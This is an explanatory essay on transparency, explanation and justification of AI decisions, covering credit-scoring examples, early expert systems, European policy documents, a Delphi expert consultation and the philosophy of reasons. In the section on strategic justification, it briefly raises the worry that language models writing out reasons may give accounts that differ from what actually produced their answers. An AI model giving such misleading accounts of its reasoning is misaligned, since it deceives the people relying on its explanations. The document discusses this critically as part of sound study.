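# Transparency and explicability of decisions by AI and autonomous systems: explanation, justification and research priorities

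## What is asked of a machine when it must account for a decision

Transparency in artificial intelligence concerns what people can find out about a decision that a machine made or helped to make: which data it used, how it reached the decision, whether the decision was right, and who is responsible for it. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to estimate patients' risks, and some robots and vehicles choose their own movements without a human operator. In *Responsible AI*, Taylor, Pickering and colleagues (2018) gathered expert advice for European research funders and described this theme as one of "transparency, justification and explicability". These are three different things, and someone who asks for one can easily be given another.

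### Scores and actions

A model here is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses a credit-scoring system as its running example. The system's inputs, which researchers call features, include income, employment status, existing debt and credit history. Its output is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated likelihood that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank picks a threshold and refuses applicants who score above it.

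Training, rather than a programmer, produces the rule that links the inputs to the output. The developers start with a formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a file of past borrowers whose repayment history the bank knows. A program runs a past borrower's data through the formula, compares the output with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole file.

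If the formula has one weight per input, anyone who can do basic arithmetic can see how each input affects the result. In a small model from Tajouri and colleagues, recent defaults have a weight of 0.5, income −0.2 and credit history −0.3, so defaults raise the risk score, while a higher income or a better history lowers it. A neural network is much harder to read. It computes many weighted sums of the inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to each, feeds the results into another layer of weighted sums, and repeats this for any further layers. With twenty inputs and two layers of a thousand sums each, the network has over a million weights. Income enters every sum in the first layer along with every other input, so no single weight represents the effect of income, and the effect of each weight depends on the values of the others. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes functions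 with millions of interdependent values, which may be too complex for people to comprehend.

A model's size is only part of what makes its decisions hard to explain. Each weight has its value because that value reduced the error on past cases, so it reflects a regularity in the data rather than a reason. Someone who asks why the bank turned her down wants a reason she can accept or dispute, such as two missed repayments last year. Somebody has to translate the weights into such a reason, and the translation can be wrong.

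The decisions of an autonomous system, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car, are harder to account for than those of a scoring model, which receives one set of inputs and returns one number. The robot repeatedly reads its sensors, estimates where things are, and picks and carries out an action, in a world that keeps changing, partly because of what the robot does. Any single action may make sense only as part of a longer plan. For example, a robot that steers away from its destination may be taking a detour around roadworks that its camera picked up a minute earlier. An account of the steering command alone would miss this, so the account also has to cover the goal, the state of the world as the system estimated it, and the alternatives that its planner did not choose. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses "decision" for both the category that a classifier assigns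 and the action that an agent selects. The shared term is convenient, but it can obscure how much more there is to account for with an agent.

The two cases also differ in the role people play. Tajouri and colleagues point out that most so-called decision tools produce a recommendation, which somebody can follow or ignore. A loan applicant can therefore ask about both the score and what the bank did with it. When a driverless car brakes, no person decides whether to act on its calculation.

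### Four requests after one refusal

Suppose a woman with an income of 900 euros a month, a stable job and two recent defaults applies for a loan. The model returns a score of 0.8, above the bank's threshold of 0.5, and the bank sends her a letter of refusal. (Her circumstances and the score follow an example in Tajouri and colleagues; the threshold and the letter are added here.) She could ask the bank for four things.

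She could ask what happened. The bank would answer with a record of the data it held about her that day, where the data came from, which version of the model ran, what it returned, and whether an employee looked at the case before the letter went out. The bank can provide this record without any insight into how the model works, but only if someone stored the information at the time, because a bank that has since retrained its model may be unable to reconstruct the old score.

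She could ask what produced the score, which is a request for an explanation. The bank might answer, "Your two recent defaults raised it most, your low income raised it too, and your stable job lowered it a little." That would be an explanation if those factors actually produced the score. A bank can keep perfect records and still be unable to answer her, because the records contain the inputs and the output but no readable account of how the system got from one to the other.

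Judging whether the refusal was right requires a justification, which measures the decision against a norm. The refusal was correct by the bank's own rule, since the score of 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.5. The applicant may reply that the threshold is too strict, that one of the defaults was a clerical error, or that a lender should not hold a default against someone who was in hospital at the time. A more detailed explanation of the score answers none of these objections and may even strengthen them, for example by revealing that the model relied on something it should have ignored. Conversely, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

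Last, she could ask what to do now. If she wants to contest the decision, she needs a person with the authority to change it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a guide for project teams, includes in its "responsibility explanation" how to request a human review, whom to contact, how long the review will take and what the reviewer will consider. If she accepts the decision but wants a different one next time, a counterfactual explanation, which states what changes would have led to approval, helps her more than an account of how her score was produced. An applicant can act on "Repay one of the two debts and apply again" without knowing anything else about the model, but not if she never had those debts.

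### Words that shift their meaning

Transparency means that those entitled to information about a system's data, design, operation and decisions can get it. An explanation is an account of how or why a system produced a given decision or action. A justification is an account of why that decision or action was right or permissible under a stated norm. The term explicability appears mostly in European ethics documents, where it names the principle that AI decisions should be intelligible and that someone should be accountable for them.

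Actual usage is much looser. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, changed its definitions within two years. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) defined transparency by whether a system's output is sufficient for judging compliance, explainability by whether people can easily understand the model's operations, and interpretability by whether the output helps them make a meaningful decision. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risk, transparency concerns "what happened", explainability "how", and interpretability "why", including what the decision means to the user. Neither set has a separate term for whether the decision was right. The Alan Turing Institute, by contrast, includes justifiability in transparency, along with the ability to know how and why a model behaved as it did.

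The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires transparency in a broad sense. According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), this includes technical documentation, system capabilities and the information that an organisation needs to interpret a system's output. Tajouri and colleagues found no definition of "explanation" anywhere in the Act. A sentence such as "decisions must be transparent and explainable" could therefore oblige a bank to keep a log, describe its model, defend its lending policy, or do all of these. The reader has to work out from the context which of the four requests the drafters meant.

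### Who is asking

The loan applicant is only one of the people with a claim to an explanation. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a paper on the research field that builds explanation methods, cites work that groups people by what they know and what they want to achieve, both of which differ considerably.

- Affected persons want to understand a decision about themselves well enough to contest it or to get a better one. Most have no technical training. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) counts businesses in this group as well, along with the consumer and workers' organisations that speak for many individuals at once. According to *Information That Matters* (2024), current explanations rarely meet the needs of the people whom algorithmic decisions affect.
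- Operators work with the system and have to know when to overrule it. An employee who must approve every output needs reasons for each case, and needs them quickly. An employee who only monitors the system, ready to stop it, has more use for a warning that conditions have moved outside those the designers planned for.
- Accident investigators arrive afterwards and cannot rerun the event. They need a time-stamped record of what the sensors registered, how the software classified it, which command followed and whether a human intervened.
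- Regulators and auditors ask whether the system as a whole complies with a standard. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that they may demand rigorous, formal documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity that end-users look for.
- Developers want to find faults and improve the model. They can read technical output that would baffle everyone else, and they can test a hunch by changing the system and running it again.

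Researchers designed many existing explanation methods for developers. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* notes that, as a result, it is often unclear whether these methods suit end users. A chart of input weights may help an engineer spot a faulty data field, but printing it on the bank's letter does not by itself answer the applicant's question.

### One decision or the whole system

Some of these people need an explanation of one decision, which researchers call a local explanation. Others need a global explanation, which covers the system's general behaviour. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the global kind by ranking inputs by their average influence on the score over many applicants. Recent defaults come first (0.55), followed by income (0.35) and employment (0.22). An applicant who has never defaulted learns almost nothing from this ranking about why she was refused.

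Individuals, and not only regulators, may need a global account as well as a local one. An applicant who suspects that the bank marks down women cannot find out from an explanation of her own score, however accurate. She needs to know how the bank treated comparable men. The Alan Turing Institute's guide lists how similar people fared among the things a person may need to hear about a particular decision. It also distinguishes accounts of outcomes from accounts of process, which give evidence that the team chose its data carefully, tested for bias and kept the system under review. Good process makes a bad decision less likely, but it cannot show that a particular decision was good.

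### Secret systems and complicated ones

People call a system a black box when they cannot see how it turns inputs into outputs, either because it is kept secret or because it is too complex. Babic and colleagues note that some models are black boxes only because their developers claim them as trade secrets. Such a model may be just a short list of points to add up. Other systems are so complex that even their developers, who have access to every weight, cannot see how they produce their outputs.

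Secrecy and complexity call for different remedies. A court or regulator can end secrecy quickly by ordering disclosure, but disclosing a large neural network gives the applicant only a file of numbers they cannot interpret. An organisation can address complexity by choosing a simpler model from the start, if one performs well enough, or by applying a method that approximates the complicated model after the fact. Babic and colleagues doubt both options for models that work on text or images. They argue that simple models of comparable quality are hard to find, and they regard the approximations as rationalisations. The two kinds of opacity can also occur together, so it is worth asking which one the owner is invoking, because the claim that an algorithm is too complex to explain is sometimes true and sometimes a way of avoiding disclosure.

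### Programs that explained themselves

Machine explanation is older than modern neural networks. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating infections. It used if-then rules supplied by medical experts, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a physician could question the program. When MYCIN asked whether an infection was hospital-acquired, the physician could type WHY, and the program would display the rule it was working on. In this case, the organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had caught it outside hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that it belonged to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displayed the larger goal, which was to identify the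 organism. Typing HOW displayed the grounds for an earlier finding, which might be another rule or the physician's own answer to an earlier question. To make this possible, the program recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including why a rule had failed.

MYCIN could thus meet two of the four requests, the record and the explanation, and its explanations were faithful, since the rules on the screen were the rules that did the work. The limits became visible when researchers used the same rules to teach medical students. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, points out that the rule left out its own basis: the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule and could not defend it. Some of its behaviour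 had no medical basis at all. The program considered bacterial before viral meningitis because it tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected the order in which people had entered them. Clancey adds that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct either. (Clancey also uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, so the loose vocabulary has a long history.)

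Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked questions aloud as they used it. Some asked how it calculated a figure, what a term meant, or why a step made sense, such as temporarily reducing the dose. The program could report that it multiplied by 0.75 when the patient's blood calcium was above 10. It could not report that high calcium makes the heart more sensitive to the drug, because the programmers had used that fact to write the code but the code did not contain it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe contains baking powder. He built a second program, XPLAIN, which wrote the dosing program from medical facts and general principles and kept a trace of each step, so that physicians who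 asked why could be given the medical reason.

Ten years after the tetracycline article, Clancey (1993) took a more modest view of such additions in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. The MYCIN researchers had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. Clancey now called them design rationales, composed after the fact, that help later readers see why somebody wrote the rule and improve it but do not prove it right. The individual weights of a trained model lack even this kind of rationale, since nobody wrote them. However, people did choose the training data, the inputs, the outcome to predict and the threshold, and the loan applicant can still ask the bank to give its reasons for those choices.

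## What European documents asked for between 2017 and 2019

Whether the bank owes the applicant those reasons is a political and legal question as well as an engineering one. Several European bodies took it up between 2017 and 2019 in non-binding resolutions, opinions and guidelines. Binding duties came separately, through data protection law and later the AI Act. Almost all of these bodies wanted transparency, some to keep people in control of machines and others to make consent meaningful or to win public trust. An account of a decision that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

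### A rationale for every decision that matters

The earliest of these texts was also the most demanding. In the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 16 February, members asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules for robots and AI. Paragraph 12 deals with transparency. Members wrote that it should always be possible to supply the rationale behind any decision made with the aid of AI that can substantively affect someone's life. It must also always be possible to reduce the system's computations to "a form comprehensible by humans". Advanced robots, finally, should carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic that contributed to the robot's decisions. (This black box is a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, and has nothing to do with the opaque systems that go by the same name.)

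The phrase "with the aid of AI" is broad enough to cover the loan applicant even if a bank employee made the final decision. But "always" is a hard requirement to meet. MYCIN could have come close because its rules were readable. A recorder attached to a neural network would capture only arithmetic, from which nobody could read the logic. Making such a computation comprehensible usually means simplifying it, and members did not say whether a simplified version would meet the requirement if it sometimes disagreed with the original. They also did not say whether a "rationale" is what produced the decision or what justifies it.

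The rest of the resolution suggests a reason for these demands, which paragraph 12 does not give. The resolution is mainly about who pays when a robot causes harm. Under the EU's product liability rules at the time, an injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Members worried that robots which learn from their own experience would behave unpredictably, and that the existing rules would then fail to identify the person responsible. A recording of what the robot did and why would help an injured person, although members did not explicitly say so.

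Explanation was a small part of what the European Parliament wanted. The official summary of its resolution *Civil law rules on robotics* covers registration, compulsory insurance and a possible legal status for robots as "electronic persons", but omits paragraph 12.

### Keeping people in command

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other civil society groups, treated transparency as a matter of control. It adopted its own-initiative opinion, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), on 31 May. In the passage that Taylor and colleagues quote, the committee called for "transparent, comprehensible and monitorable AI systems" whose operation is accountable, including after the event. It also wanted someone to establish which decisions people may hand over to machines.

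The committee called its position "human-in-command". Catelijne Muller, who led the work on the opinion, explained in the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* press release that people should keep technical control of AI and also decide if, when and how to use it. According to Agence Europe's news report *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, her scheme was that a human should decide when the risk is high, possibly with a machine's help. Otherwise the machine may decide, but only if a human can explain its "reasons".

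Muller's approach makes explanation a condition of delegating a decision to a system, so an organisation that cannot explain the system has to leave the decision to its own staff. Parliament, by contrast, wanted a rationale to be available for decisions that machines had already helped to make. Muller's rule is practical, but it leaves a gap, because a supervisor may be able to explain the system to colleagues without having explained anything to the person the decision went against.

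The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent body that advises the Commission's president, also tied transparency to control. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) discusses transparency under autonomy, one of its nine principles, rather than as a separate principle. The group meant human autonomy, and it put quotation marks around "autonomous" systems because, in its view, only human beings can set their own norms. It held that people must be free to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to a machine. Without transparency and predictability, the group reasoned, users could not intervene or stop a system when they thought morality required it.

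The argument works well for people who can intervene while a system is running. The driver of a partly automated car needs to be warned in time to act when the car has misread the road, but does not need a full account of the software. A refused loan applicant has no such chance to intervene, and other parts of the statement serve the applicant better. Under the heading of dignity, the group wanted limits on how algorithms classify people, especially people who do not know they are being classified. It also defined accountability as the obligation to provide an account, and treated it as a form of moral responsibility that nobody can shift to a machine. On that view, the bank must answer for the refusal even if its model provides no explanation.

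The statement's autonomy principle, however, is hard to reconcile with its opening pages. There the group wrote that it is impossible to understand exactly how AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the human champion. It described the actions of systems based on deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, as often no longer intelligible or open to scrutiny. One reason it gave was that the training data may no longer be available. If this description is right, either the autonomy principle rules out many of these systems or "transparency" has to mean something weaker, such as behaving predictably, and the group did not say which it intended.

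### Explicability becomes a principle

According to Taylor and colleagues, the Commission promised in April 2018 to produce ethics guidelines by the end of the year, based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and listed "algorithmic transparency" as one of the topics. It left the content of the guidelines to a new High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) writes that the Commission set up this independent group in June 2018 and asked it for the guidelines and for policy and investment recommendations.

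The 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence took the principles in their *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) from AI4People, a project whose paper the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues had published earlier that year. AI4People had surveyed the ethics group's nine principles and 36 others, from sources such as the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI and a committee of the UK House of Lords. It sorted them under four headings that Beauchamp and Childress had proposed for medicine: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. Parliament had named the same four in 2017 and put transparency in a longer list of "other" principles. AI4People instead added a fifth principle for AI, which it called explicability.

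The unusual word was deliberate. As a footnote in the draft explains, the literature normally speaks of "explainability", and Floridi and colleagues chose "explicability" to cover intelligibility as well, and so to capture the need for both transparency and accountability. That puts two of the applicant's requests under one name: how the system arrived at its output, and who answers for it. (Some philosophers later disputed whether explicability belongs among ethical principles at all.)

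In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence justified explicability mainly through consent. It reasoned that human dignity requires people to be free to make choices about their own lives, that choosing freely requires informed consent, and that nobody can give informed consent to a system they do not understand. This framework comes from medicine, where a patient hears about an operation beforehand and can decline it. Someone deciding whether to install a health app is in a similar position, but a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car is not, and a loan applicant wants an explanation after the decision, when there is nothing left to consent to. The reasoning is also partly circular, since the draft makes explicability a precondition of informed consent and then recommends seeking informed consent to achieve explicability.

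The draft asks that people be able to understand and audit AI systems "at varying levels of comprehension and expertise". It also extends transparency to business models, so that people know what the developers and users of a system intend. Individuals and groups may ask the developer, the organisation using the system or another company in the supply chain for evidence of the basic parameters and instructions behind a decision. The group was more cautious than Parliament about what is achievable. It asked developers to make individual decisions traceable to their inputs "to the extent possible", and warned that transparency can enable misuse.

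The draft received more than 500 comments. Some critics rejected the whole approach, including AlgorithmWatch in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* (2019). The final version, published on 8 April 2019, dropped beneficence as a separate principle, leaving four, and kept explicability. How much explicability a system needs now depends on the context. The draft had already noted that recommending songs is less sensitive than recommending critical medical treatment.

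The guidelines turn the principles into seven requirements, summarised on the European Commission's official web page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Under the transparency requirement, organisations should be open about their data, systems and business models, and should explain decisions in a way that suits the person concerned. They should also tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. Redress and auditing come under a separate requirement, accountability. The group also wrote an assessment list to help organisations apply the requirements. Volunteers tested it from June to December 2019, and the final version came out in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist.

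In two years, the documents went from asking for a rationale for every significant decision to asking for an amount of explanation that varies with the case. This change is sensible, since hardly anyone needs a reasoned account of a song recommendation. But under a voluntary checklist, the organisation itself judges how much explanation a case needs, and a bank that finds its model hard to explain has an incentive to conclude that its customers need little explanation.

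### The 2018 consultation

Taylor and colleagues asked experts what research Europe should fund, rather than writing principles. The organisers, from the University of Southampton's IT Innovation Centre, were working on a Commission-funded project. They used the Delphi method, which consults a panel in rounds. The organisers turn the panel's opinions into statements, ask the members to vote on them, and reword any that still divide the panel in the next round.

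They first searched the literature for experts in AI regulation, AI ethics, legal and moral responsibility, and explainable and transparent AI. They hoped for a panel of 10 to 20 and expected one or two in ten to reply, so they invited 88 experts.

In the first round, each expert received a briefing note and two open questions, which asked what research is needed on beneficial AI and responsible machines and why that research matters. Twelve people answered in detail, including specialists in law, philosophy, robotics, sociology and explainable AI. Two researchers separately picked out opinions and recommendations from the answers and merged those that made the same point. They then met and agreed on a single list of assertions under six themes, including transparency.

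Ten experts took part in the second round. They marked each assertion on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or as "not relevant", and could add comments. The organisers counted strong and ordinary agreement together, did the same for disagreement, and declared a consensus if one side had more than twice as many votes as the other. If all ten experts took a side, this required at least seven votes. Twenty-two assertions reached consensus. The organisers rewrote the rest as 18 new ones, and eight experts voted on these in the third round, which produced consensus on 11.

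The organisers count 33 research priorities, but one of these records a rejection. By 6 votes to 1, the panel disagreed that AI research should concentrate on applications where AI is known to outperform humans.

### The four assertions on transparency

All four transparency assertions passed in the second round, with all ten experts voting.

| Assertion | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions need to be transparent, explained and justified | 9 | 1 |
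| Lay people, and not only technical experts, need to understand AI decisions | 8 | 2 |
| Both the provenance of data and algorithmic decisions need transparency | 8 | 2 |
| A transparent machine needs a track record of reliability, and its past behaviour must be comprehensible | 8 | 2 |

The first assertion got the most support but is the hardest to interpret, because it put three requirements ("transparent, explained and justified") to a single vote. A panellist who thought explanation essential but justification impossible would have had to agree or disagree with the whole assertion. In another theme, the organisers noticed after the vote that an assertion about responsibility contained two independent claims, and they discussed the two separately. They did not separate the three requirements here, and they report no comment from the one person who disagreed, so we cannot tell which requirement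 that person objected to.

The comments are more useful on lay understanding. One of the dissenters did not think that decisions "need to be understood", but said they should be explained as far as feasible and made available for checking and revision. This is a good objection, because most people cannot follow the engineering report on a bridge and rely on a competent stranger to do so. Similarly, a bank could open its model to an expert from a consumer organisation, who might find a fault that the applicant would never spot from her own letter. The applicant would still need to understand enough to know that she had something to complain about.

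A panellist on the other side agreed with the assertion "only because it is a good way to generate trust", and said that understandable AI is not intrinsically better. Many companies would probably agree, but it is risky to base a duty to explain on trust. If the only aim is to make people trust the system, a pleasant but false explanation works as well as a true one until someone discovers that it is false.

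None of the panellists gave a reason for their vote on provenance. The organisers assumed that the panel meant both the data used to train a system and the data fed into it for a decision. In their summary, they reworded the assertion the panel had voted on as a clearer recommendation to record the provenance of both kinds of data, and of the decisions themselves, to provide an audit trail.

One panellist thought the track record was in the wrong place. The panellist wrote that there are many ways to be transparent, and that reliability and comprehensible behaviour matter for trust, "not necessarily transparency". Even trust does not require both reliability and comprehensible behaviour. The objection is correct, since a lift that has run for thirty years without an accident has an excellent record even if its passengers know nothing about how it works. The organisers seem to have accepted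 the objection, because their final recommendations list the track record among the things that make a system trustworthy.

Some of the panel's most relevant remarks came up under other themes. On remedies for malfunctions, one expert wrote that lack of transparency was the bigger problem, especially at large social media companies, because it makes redress very hard to obtain. Another, commenting on research to help users of AI guard against discrimination, thought it more important to help people who are affected by a system but don't use it, since they have few opportunities to learn about it. The loan applicant is one of these people, but none of the four transparency assertions mentions them.

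### What ten votes can show

These figures don't measure how widely experts held these views. Only 12 of the 88 people invited gave a detailed answer in the first round, and they may have cared about the subject more than the rest. The organisers listed the assertions in order of the strength of consensus, but the difference between 9 to 1 and 8 to 2 is one person, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions from the order. Other topics, such as safety certification and the effects of AI on workers, won all ten votes, but that is also a difference of only one or two people.

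The organisers had also raised transparency with the panel before anyone answered, so someone was likely to bring it up. One of the four fields they recruited from was explainable and transparent AI. Their briefing note later became the basis of the report's background section, which discusses the opacity of neural networks and earlier attempts to build robots that answer the question "why did you do that?".

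The Delphi method's main strength is that panels can vote again on improved wording. The transparency assertions passed at the first vote, so nobody rewrote them or voted on them again. A higher threshold for consensus might have produced a more useful result, because the objections about lay understanding and track records would have led to a third-round vote on more precise statements.

"Priorities" is also too strong a word, because the experts judged each assertion separately and never had to choose between them, as a funder with a fixed budget must. The four transparency assertions describe how AI systems ought to be, and aren't really about research. Elsewhere, the panel did endorse statements that "research is needed into" a topic, such as whether and how an AI system's decisions can be rolled back. A research funder still has to work out what prevents AI systems from being as transparent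 as the four assertions require, and which of those obstacles research could remove.

A panel this small can raise considerations that the organisers had not thought of, and for that purpose a single well-argued comment is more useful than the vote. The consultation provides a reasonable list of things to look into, but weak evidence about which matter most.

Taylor and colleagues compared their results with the Commission's plans, the EESC's opinion and the ethics group's statement, and found broad agreement on the main themes. This agreement adds only limited support, because it is easy to agree on themes as broad as "transparency". The later documents also drew on the earlier ones. AI4People surveyed the ethics group's principles, and the High-Level Expert Group then adopted AI4People's principles.

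### What the drafters left open

Two of these documents come close to asking for faithful explanations, meaning ones that report what produced a decision. The European Parliament wanted robots to record the logic that contributed to their decisions, and the 2018 draft by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence would let people request evidence of the factors involved in a prediction. Neither passage says how anyone could check that an explanation matches that logic or those factors. A bank could write an applicant a short, clear letter, suited to her level of knowledge, and attribute her score to her income when her address produced it. The letter could still build trust, but if she used it to contest the decision, she would dispute the wrong factor.

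The documents also give no test for comprehensibility. Parliament wanted computations that "humans" can comprehend, the High-Level Expert Group wanted them intelligible at different levels of expertise, and the consultation's panel wanted lay people to understand decisions. An applicant might say that she understands the letter without being able to predict what the bank would have decided if she had earned 200 euros more. The first kind of understanding is much easier to bring about. The panel also called for decisions to be "justified" without specifying a norm, which could be the bank's lending policy, discrimination law or some wider idea of fairness.

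The documents conflict most sharply over systems that work well but that nobody can explain. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts a dangerous infection more accurately than doctors do, but the model's developers cannot say how. Read literally, paragraph 12 of Parliament's resolution would bar the hospital from using the model for any decision that matters to a patient. Muller would have let the doctors consult it if they made the decision themselves. Under the 2019 guidelines, the hospital would have to consider how much explanation the situation calls for, and a life-threatening infection calls for a good deal.

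## How justifying a decision differs from explaining it

Whether the hospital may use its infection model depends on whether people can know a decision is right when they cannot say what produced it. Philosophers long ago distinguished justifying a human action, which means showing that it was right, from explaining it, which means saying what produced it. Several writers on AI have borrowed these terms.

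### Reasons, motives and causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is one the person believed favoured the act and acted on. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains the act, even if nobody thinks it favours the act.

Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. If ministers introduced it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, their motivating reason was the shareholding. Reducing obesity is still a good reason for the tax, but it isn't why they acted.

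Motivating and explanatory reasons can differ too. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so nothing justifies the killing. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, which he thinks counts in favour of killing her. His jealousy also explains the killing, but he doesn't see it as a reason to kill her.

In a 1963 article, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that explaining an act by the person's reasons means naming its causes. On his account, such a reason combines a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain sort with a belief that this act is of that sort. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought that only a causal view could account for the fact that people often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one of them. For example, a minister may have child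 obesity as a reason to vote for the tax, but vote for it because of the shares.

A credit model has no attitudes or beliefs in the ordinary sense, so it has "motives" only figuratively at best, although the people who chose its inputs and threshold certainly had motives. Davidson's "because" is easier to apply to the model. Roughly, an input helped to cause the score if the score would have been different without it, and engineers can test this by rerunning the model with that input changed.

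Babic and colleagues use these distinctions to argue that the usual methods for explaining complex models are meant to provide motivating reasons but fail to do so. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply without looking inside the model.

### Two letters about one refusal

Suppose the bank's model gave the loan applicant a high risk score mainly because past borrowers from streets near her address often failed to repay. A letter telling her this would accurately explain the refusal but would not justify it. She could still ask why her neighbours' debts should count against her, or whether her address is a proxy for her ethnic origin.

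Now suppose the bank sends a different letter, saying that her debts are 48% of her income and that its credit policy rules out loans to anyone whose debts exceed 45%, to keep borrowers from taking on more than they can afford. (The 45% rule comes from an example in Tajouri and colleagues.) Both statements are true and the policy is sensible, so the refusal was right. But the model never calculated the ratio, so the letter justifies the refusal without explaining how the model reached it.

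A mismatch between the justification for a refusal and its actual cause can harm the applicant even if the bank should have refused her anyway. She may spend a year paying off her debts and then be refused again because of her address. Her neighbour, who has no debts, is also refused, and the bank has no good reason to offer him or her. A justification that played no part in a decision can show that the decision was right, but it gives no assurance about the next one.

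Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it likes to hire locally to support the community, but its real purpose may be to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. They call such a justification strategic because the company replaces its true reasons with ones its audience will accept. Language models that write out reasons for their answers raise a similar worry.

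An excuse differs from a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a host who unknowingly serves guests a poisoned cake. Some philosophers hold that the host was justified, given what he knew. Others say that serving the cake was wrong but that his ignorance excuses him. The bank would be in the same position if one of the applicant's two defaults turned out to be a clerical error that it could not have known about. On either view, the bank's earlier ignorance gives it no reason to let the refusal stand once she has shown it the error.

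### What a justification needs

A justification of the refusal has to start from a norm, such as the 45% limit. It also needs the relevant facts, which are the applicant's debts and income, and it has to connect them to the norm by dividing debts by income, comparing the result with the limit and checking that no exception applies. Finally, it needs evidence that the decision was actually made on this basis, because otherwise the bank could look for an acceptable rule afterwards.

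It is often hard to show that a norm justifies a decision, because most norms supply what philosophers call pro tanto reasons, which count to some extent but can be outweighed by stronger reasons. For example, two recent defaults count against granting a loan, and a new permanent job counts in favour. Listing the factors it considered does not justify the bank's decision unless the bank can also say why some of them outweigh the others.

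Researchers disagree about whether a justification must refer to a norm outside the system, such as a law or an ethical standard. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer hold that it must. Tajouri and colleagues reply that an external norm isn't strictly necessary, and that a justification aims to win the recipient's reasoned acceptance.

However, acceptance is a poor test of whether a decision was right. If acceptance were enough, the company's story about hiring locally would justify the decision whenever an applicant believed it. Acceptance still matters, because people who reject the norm will keep fighting the decision.

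Whether justifying a decision requires evidence of its real basis is also disputed. Babic and colleagues compare a machine's decision to a trial judge's ruling on appeal. An American appeals court looks for legal errors and asks whether the stated reasons are sound. It doesn't try to find out whether the judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favours the police. By analogy, a hospital or bank could defend a decision with good reasons without examining the model's inner workings. But they concede in a footnote that evidence of the judge taking a bribe would be relevant. If some causes can discredit a decision whatever its stated reasons, somebody has to be able to look for them, and a model's reliance on a proxy for race is one such cause.

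According to *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, justifying a legal decision and explaining it rationally both mean showing that the reasons for the decision prevail over the reasons against it. Someone who justifies the decision endorses those reasons, while someone who explains it reports the decision-maker's reasons. A bank clerk who thinks the 45% limit is too strict can therefore explain a refusal without justifying it. This account works for decisions that somebody reached by weighing reasons, but it doesn't cover the effect of an address on a score, which nobody weighed.

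### Justifying the system in advance

One group of proposals starts with the system, before it has decided anyone's case. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) argue that a system's owners should publish the goal they built it for and any moral limits on how it pursues that goal. The owners should also disclose how developers made the goal measurable and how well the system performs on that measure, and prove that they apply the same system to everyone.

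One example is a stadium that is considering face recognition to keep out terrorists. The goal is to prevent an attack without treating groups unfairly or disrupting the match. The vendor discloses that it trained the system to maximise the percentage of correct classifications, so the training gave equal weight to letting in a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan. The vendor measures fairness by whether error rates are equal across race and gender groups. It then publishes the error rates, describes the test photographs and states whether the system works worse in poor light.

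Each disclosure gives critics something specific to challenge. A security expert can object that missing a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan. Others can dispute the definition of fairness or point to racial bias in the database of suspects. If the vendor had only advertised a "highly accurate" system, nobody could have made these objections.

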